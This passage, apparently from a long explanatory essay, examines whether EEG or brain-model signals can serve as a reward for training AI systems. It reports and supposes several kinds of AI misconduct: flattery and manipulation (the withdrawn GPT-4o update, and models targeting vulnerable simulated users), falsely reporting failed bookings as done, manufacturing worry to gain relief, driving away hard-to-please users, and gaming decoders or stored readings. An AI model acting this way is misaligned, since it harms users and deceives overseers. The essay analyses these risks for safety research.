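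In three new people, sentences chosen to excite the network raised its response by 85.7% over ordinary sentences, and sentences chosen to suppress it lowered the response by 97.5%. A second experiment, which presented the sentences in blocks to four more people, found a smaller rise of 12.9% and a smaller fall of 56.6%. Optimising against a model of the brain can therefore change activity in real brains, including those of people whose data were not used to build the model.

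The exciting sentences were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." A typical sentence from the other group was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues also had 3,600 people rate the sentences. The brain response tended to be higher for sentences rated less plausible (a correlation of −0.30), less grammatical (−0.31) and less positive (−0.22). The researchers also edited random sentences step by step to raise the predicted response. This increased the measured response in two people by 57%, but the edited sentences often resembled lists of words.

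The researchers searched for sentences that affected the brain's language network because they wanted to learn what it responds to. The search picked one sentence in every 7,200 solely for its effect on the brain, and nothing in the procedure required the sentence to make sense. An assistant given the same reward would presumably also write for that effect, whether or not its sentences made sense, though nobody has proposed the language network as a measure of approval.

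*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used a similar search to generate images that would raise the predicted response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Most of the images showed people with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Images meant to lower the response mainly showed buildings and vehicles. When six new people viewed the images in a scanner, the faces produced a stronger amygdala response than the starting pictures did.

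The generated faces worked no better than the best natural photographs, so the search found no super-stimulus. But images that had begun as different scenes often became very similar as the search went on, and Chen and colleagues stopped it early partly to keep them distinct. A picture service that optimized for this reward without stopping early might show everyone much the same grinning face, whatever they had asked for.

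*MindPilot* used live EEG instead of a prediction. Ten people each memorised a target image and then looked at a series of other images. The system compared their EEG with the expected response to the target and used the result to choose what to show next. Participants rated the images as increasingly similar to their target over ten rounds. The analysis comparing EEG scores with these ratings excluded four of the ten people because their recordings were poor, so the evidence that the two are linked is weaker.

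Its developers point out that different images can evoke similar EEG. A reward computed from EEG alone would give such images the same score, even if the viewer wanted one and disliked the other. The developers used ratings in their emotion task, so they didn't have to infer feelings from EEG, but a physiological reward model would have to.

### Optimising against a predicted brain

A developer might also use an encoding model as the reward, as Zhuang and colleagues did for their simulated car. Meta's TRIBE v2 makes this easy to try. It takes in video, sound and speech and predicts the fMRI response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Meta trained it on more than 500 hours of scans from over 700 people.

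In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), the model's predictions matched the direction of an earlier colour experiment's results in seven of nine clusters of brain activity.

The predicted response is also easy to inflate. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) adjusted an image step by step to raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other things. The images developed eyes, noses and mouths, so the model had learned something true about the region. But the optimised image reached a predicted response of 0.34, against 0.08 for a photograph of a face. A colour version also acquired a fine pink and teal texture, which they attribute to the search exploiting the extra freedom of colour. They didn't scan anyone, so the fourfold increase in the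 model's prediction may not occur in any brain.

A search for the images that most strongly activate a learned face detector found some that activated it more than an actual face did. The search needed only one consumer graphics card. This result is the closest observed parallel to Yudkowsky's smiling faces.

A high predicted response might still be useful if it correlated with something people do. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this because people increasingly use such models as ready-made predictors of engagement. They took the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, calculated how strongly each second should drive the whole surface of the brain, and compared this with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most.

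People tend to replay the openings of videos, and the predicted response often declines over a clip, so replays and predictions can correlate for reasons unrelated to content. After removing such trends, the researchers found a correlation of 0.058 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation, 0.040. The model also didn't identify the more popular videos, but that test was weak because all 48 were already popular.

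A trained readout of the predicted brain activity reached a correlation of 0.47 with the replay record, but so did a control that ignored the brain and predicted the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for timing, the readout's predictions matched a video's own replay record (0.14) no better than they matched the records of unrelated videos (0.15). A company that had stopped testing after the first result might have sold a brain-based engagement score that contained no information about the particular video.

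Sahu and Pandey offer two explanations. The model predicts an average person's response, which may remove the variation that matters for behaviour. It also covers only the surface of the brain, so it omits the nucleus accumbens, a deep region whose measured activity predicted crowdfunding results in a study by Genevsky and colleagues. A model that included this region might do better. For now, someone who trained a video generator on TRIBE's overall predicted response could probably raise that number a great deal, but would have little reason to expect people to watch more, let alone approve.

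### Changing the person

The error Hibbard admitted can arise through everyday use, without brain surgery or drugs. A person's reaction depends on what they expect, and an assistant they use every day helps form those expectations. A consistently poor system's reward would recover once observers got used to failure, as with the ninth spilled coffee.

Training would select this strategy only if the reward covered a long enough period. A system trained on each reaction separately isn't rewarded for causing a week of bad reactions that leads to a year of calm ones. Developers would create that incentive if they trained an assistant on its total reward over months, perhaps because they wanted it to care about long-term satisfaction.

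Relief is a quicker way to raise the signal. A travel assistant might say that the last flight home is probably full, wait while the user worries, and then announce that it has found a seat. The user smiles more than they would at an ordinary booking. Whether this increases the total reward depends on how the reward treats the worry. In the learning model used for ErrPs, suppose that outcomes go from 1 to 0 and later back to 1, and that expectations shift by half of each prediction error. The disappointments add up to −2 and the pleasant surprises to +2. The assistant gains nothing from the episode if frowns subtract as much as smiles add, but it gains 2 points each time if the camera counts only smiles, even though the travel plans are no better than before.

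An assistant can also raise the average signal by changing which users are measured. Suppose eight users give an average signal of 0.8 and two dissatisfied ones give 0.2. The overall average is 0.68, but it rises to 0.80 if the two leave. A system trained on the average signal of its remaining users could therefore earn more reward by being unhelpful to anyone who is hard to please. Hibbard's warning about the deaths of unhappy people describes a more extreme version of this problem.

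Better measurement would make some of this reward hacking easier. A decoder calibrated to a single wearer measures that person more accurately, so it also gives the system better feedback on what soothes or amuses them, whereas an encoding model that predicts an average brain gives the system no way to learn what a particular person is susceptible to.

### Changing the decoder or the sensor

Finally, a system could exploit the equipment that measures the signal. Researchers have long known that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause large errors in learned models, such as decoders. A system usually can't edit the EEG, but it chooses what the person sees and hears, which affects the EEG. It might come across a rhythm of flashing or scrolling that causes the decoder to misclassify the EEG as calm. Training would reinforce that rhythm even though nobody knew why it worked.

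If talking or chewing masks ErrPs, a robot that made its mistakes while the observer was talking would receive fewer penalties. Similarly, if the software records no error whenever the signal drops out, an assistant would receive no penalties after the user took the headset off, and it could learn to irritate people in whatever way led them to remove it.

An agent with access to the computer that stores the readings might also change them. This would require much more capability and opportunity, and the fault would lie mainly in the computer's security. Any reward stored on a computer has this weakness, whether it comes from a scalp sensor or a thumbs-up button.

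### What has already happened with ratings

Rewards that aren't based on bodily signals can also produce flattery and manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in a trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

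Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some models learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

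The simulated users were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would fall for this. But together with the withdrawn update, it shows that ordinary language models can change the stimulus and exploit the person without using a headset.

Bodily signals might prevent some of this, since a polite user may wince at the praise before giving it a thumbs-up. But people who enjoy flattery would react with pleasure and also rate it highly, and they can later change the rating but not the reaction.

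A sensor would also give the system more data on how to please users. Someone who spends two minutes reading an answer usually gives it one rating or none. A device that took one reading a second would produce 120 in that time, each tied to a particular sentence. Even if most of the readings were noise, a system trained on them could learn much faster which phrases work on which people.

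## Which tests and uses would make such a signal acceptable

A fair test of a physiological proxy has to separate approval from the states that usually accompany it. Most existing experiments don't, because their bad outcomes are also surprising, difficult or unpleasant. A better study would vary surprise, difficulty and unpleasantness independently of whether the outcome was bad, and ask people for their judgement after they had learned the facts.

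### A study that the signal could fail

In one possible design, 180 people visit a laboratory three times, a week apart. On each visit they wear the sensors and read 32 answers from an AI assistant to practical questions, such as which train ticket to buy for a particular trip. The researchers prepare the answers so that four things vary:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
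| Quality | The answer is right | It contains a costly mistake |
| Surprise | It recommends what the participant predicted | It recommends something else |
| Effort | The wording is plain | The same content is in dense prose |
| Mood | The answer follows a cheerful film clip | It follows a gloomy one |

This gives 16 combinations, each appearing twice per visit. Every question has two good solutions, so an unexpected recommendation can be right. A careful reader could spot half of the mistakes, but nobody could spot the rest without more information.

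The researchers then need to find out what participants approve of. A week after reading each answer, participants see it again, along with the ticket's actual cost and a specialist's corrections. They take as long as they like, give their reasons and score the answer from 0 to 10. They judge the last set of answers at a fourth visit, without sensors. For a random half of the answers, participants also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on first reading, so the researchers can then check whether the signal predicts the later judgement better than a click does.

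The decoder trains on the first two visits of 120 participants. The researchers test it on the third visit of the other 60, when the questions are about rental contracts instead of travel. If the finished product will need calibration, these 60 people calibrate it on their first visit, so the calibration has to last two weeks. Suppose the signal is 0.2 standard deviations higher for answers people approve of, and this gap varies between people by about as much. With 60 people and about equal numbers of approved and disapproved answers, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the researchers would almost certainly detect it. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10, so a signal that failed this test would be of little use.

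An invented result shows what should count against the signal. The table gives the decoder's average score, where 1 means certain approval:

| | Participant later approves | Participant later disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected answer | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The score is 0.10 higher for approved answers in both rows, so a developer could truthfully report that it tracks approval. But surprise lowers the score by 0.30, so the decoder gives higher scores to expected answers that people came to regret than to unexpected ones that they were glad of. A developer who tested only expected good answers and unexpected bad ones would have found a gap of 0.40 and attributed all of it to approval.

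The researchers should commit in advance to rejecting the signal as a measure of approval if surprise, effort or mood changes it more than approval does, or if the decoder does equally well after they shuffle the recordings between answers. They should also check that the signal is the same for answers with hidden mistakes as for correct ones, since participants had no way of noticing those mistakes. If it differs, the decoder is probably using something other than approval, such as the length of the answer.

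Even this study would have gaps. A week is too short to judge pension advice, and the specialist could be wrong.

### Testing the trained system

A signal that passes the first study still needs a second test, because training can produce behaviour that the study didn't include, as when the system in the earlier example learns to soothe its observer.

For the second test, the researchers train a system on the signal and keep versions from before training, after a little training and after a lot. New participants, who don't know which version they are using, wear the sensors and give delayed judgements as before. If the signal correlated with approval at 0.3 in the first study, raising it by one standard deviation should raise approval by about 0.3 standard deviations.

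The signal is unfit to be a reward for heavy training if the heavily trained version of the system raises it more than the lightly trained one but people approve of that version less. This holds even if the signal did well in the first study. The developer would also have to repeat the test after giving the system new abilities.

### From asking a question to setting the reward

Not every use requires a signal this good. The risk depends largely on how hard training pushes on the signal:

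| Use | Result of a wrong reading | Pressure on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to ask the person | A needless question, or a missed one | None, if silence doesn't count as approval |
| A check kept out of training | A needless investigation, or false reassurance | Slight, from choosing between versions |
| One term beside ratings | The system may learn the error | Strong, but ratings can oppose it |
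| The sole reward | The system learns the error | Strong and unopposed |

The earlier decoder raised 230 alarms in 1,000 actions and caught 40 of the 50 that the person disapproved of. If an assistant asked "Was that what you wanted?" after each alarm, it could uncover those 40. Asking after 230 randomly chosen actions would uncover about 12. Training would then use the person's answers rather than the alarms.

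The designer shouldn't count the 770 moments without an alarm as approval, because the system would then gain by keeping the person calm, and the signal would be a reward again. One solution is to ask about a random tenth of these moments too, which the system couldn't prevent by soothing people, and count each answer ten times. The decoder misses 10 of the 50 actions, so the 77 extra questions would uncover one of them on average. Counting it ten times and adding the 40 actions the decoder catches gives the correct total of 50.

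A developer can also train on ratings alone and use the signal only to compare finished versions. If thumbs-up clicks and frowns both become more common, someone should read the conversations. This check gets weaker the more the developer relies on it, because adjusting a system until its signal looks good slowly optimises the signal. Releasing the best-scoring of ten versions also optimises it, through best-of-10 sampling.

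Adding the signal to a reward based on ratings, as Donoso proposes, puts it under direct pressure. In the soothing example, the system divides its effort between work, w, and soothing, m. The signal is w + 2m, while approval is w − m. Suppose that ratings equal w + cm, where c is how much soothing impresses the raters, and that the signal has weight α:

reward = (w + cm) + α(w + 2m)

If the system uses all its effort, so that w = 1 − m, moving effort from work to soothing raises the reward whenever α is greater than 1 − c. If raters object to soothing as much as they would on reflection (c = −1), the system keeps all its effort on work for any α below 2. If soothing impresses them half as much as work does (c = 0.5), an α above 0.5 is enough to shift all its effort to soothing. If soothing impresses them as much as work does (c = 1), any positive α is enough. Ratings therefore protect against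 a fault in the signal, such as rewarding soothing, only to the extent that raters don't share it.

A physiological signal used as the sole reward would have to rank outputs correctly even when the system had learned to produce those outputs because they raise the signal. If the signal is used only to decide when to ask people whether they approve, it only has to find disapproval more often than asking at random would.

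### Remedies and their limits

An obvious remedy is to average several signals, so that their errors partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps when AI models act as judges, and the same arithmetic applies to sensors. If J judges make errors of equal size that correlate with one another at ρ on average, combining them is as good as combining

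J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. Five sensors with unrelated errors count as five. With ρ at 0.5 they count as 1.7, and a hundred sensors would still count as fewer than two. Bodily signals probably share many errors, since a slammed door can quicken the heart, make the palms sweat and change the EEG all at once.

Comparing the sensors with one another won't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't identify such an error, because the scores would be the same if the judges were right and the true quality were different. Detecting it requires comparing the scores with an outside standard. Random noise in that standard looks just like a shared error, so they recommend two standards of very different kinds. For the train tickets, these could be the delayed judgements and a check of the actual prices.

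Experiments with language models show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a system trained on the combined verdict of several models got better at maths problems and then worse, while its reward kept rising.

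Capping the reward limits the damage from extreme readings, but a system can still reach the cap without doing honest work. In the soothing example, honest work alone can raise the signal to 1. If the designer caps the reward there, the system gains nothing by pushing the signal to 2. But it can reach 1 by spending half its effort on soothing and none on work. If training penalises effort at all, it would favour this option, which gives an approval of −0.5. That is better than the −1 without a cap, but worse than if the system did nothing.

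Stopping early helps if approval rises before it falls, as accuracy did in the maths experiment. A developer can't tell from the signal when to stop, but could save copies of the system throughout training, collect delayed judgements on each, and release the copy that people approved of most.

A developer can also update the decoder with recordings of people reacting to the system's new behaviour. This helps only if the new labels come from people's considered judgements. With such labels, the decoder can learn to tell soothed people from satisfied people if their recordings differ. If the recordings are the same, it can learn only to be less confident that a calm person approves.

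Another approach is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. Designers often train several copies of the model and subtract a penalty from the reward where the copies disagree. This can discourage unfamiliar behaviour, such as a robot moving faster than any in the recordings, because the copies are likely to score it differently. But if every copy has learned from the same recordings to treat a reader's calm as approval, they will all give a soothing answer a high score. Disagreement is still useful as another reason to ask the person.

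### Would brain data make a reward model more robust?

Donoso also suggests training the reward model to predict neural signals as well as ratings. A model trained only on ratings may learn a shortcut, such as giving higher scores to answers with bullet points. If it also has to predict readers' brain responses, it may have to represent more of what they understood. The developer could then use only the predicted rating as the reward, so raising the neural signal would not directly increase the system's reward.

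According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, small experiments suggest that models trained with brain data can cope better with unfamiliar data. Donoso cites improvements from recordings of only six or eight people. However, unfamiliar data is an easier test than optimisation. A photograph taken in fog may confuse a model, but nobody has picked it from thousands as the most confusing. Brain data also can't correct an error that ratings share. If flattery earns high ratings and produces a strong response in reward regions, a model that predicts both will score it highly on both. Donoso presents the method as a theoretical proposal that still needs experiments, and acknowledges the risk of overfitting to small datasets.

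A developer could test the idea by training four reward models on the same ratings. The first would use only the ratings, the second would also predict the raters' EEG, and the third would predict EEG shuffled between answers. The fourth would get extra ratings that cost as much as the EEG sessions. The developer would then train a system with each reward model and compare the systems using delayed judgements. If the system trained with the real EEG model did best, brain data would have proved useful as a training aid, and the developer would not need to show that EEG measures approval.

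### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

A valid signal may still be illegal to use. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban is based partly on concerns about validity. Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These shortcomings correspond to three of the four criteria Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The recital also mentions discrimination and intrusion into people's private lives, which a more accurate decoder wouldn't necessarily prevent. The ban has no exception for accurate systems, so passing a validation study wouldn't make a headset lawful at work.

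The ban covers EEG, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, whose sources include EEG, voice, gait and heartbeats. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which the data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. A worker's EEG can therefore count as biometric data under the Act even if nobody uses it to identify the worker. The wording of a typed comment doesn't count as biometric data, so an employer can still use software to analyse the sentiment of written feedback. Marassi (2025) points out in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the guidelines are not binding.

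The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and surprise, and the Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. If Zander Labs moved its warehouse trial from California to the Netherlands, the tags for intention and surprise, at least, would probably be illegal. Mental workload is harder to classify. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so the ban doesn't cover it, but the Commission says employers may not measure boredom, or anxiety based on stress levels, unless there is a specific danger, such as from heavy machinery.

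The ban may also affect how developers collect training data. The Commission's definition of a workplace includes virtual ones and covers contractors and volunteers as well as employees. It therefore seems to include people paid to rate AI answers while a decoder estimates their satisfaction, even though the developer is interested in the answers, not the raters. The Act has separate exemptions for scientific research and for development before a product's release, which might cover a validation study and perhaps some of this rating work.

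The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Medical uses do not include monitoring employees' general well-being, and safety means protecting life and health, not property. Employers may not reuse the data for other purposes, so a company that monitored crane drivers' stress to prevent accidents could not use the recordings to train a reward model.

The ban was still in force in early December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, adding prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The amendment rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Enforcement of the older prohibitions began on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

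The Act generally allows emotion recognition outside workplaces and educational institutions but classifies it as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that tracks players' excitement and frustration to improve a game. A home assistant that learned from its user's facial expressions would probably be high-risk too. The amendment postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). If such an assistant learned to manipulate its user in harmful ways, the Act's separate ban on such manipulation could already apply.
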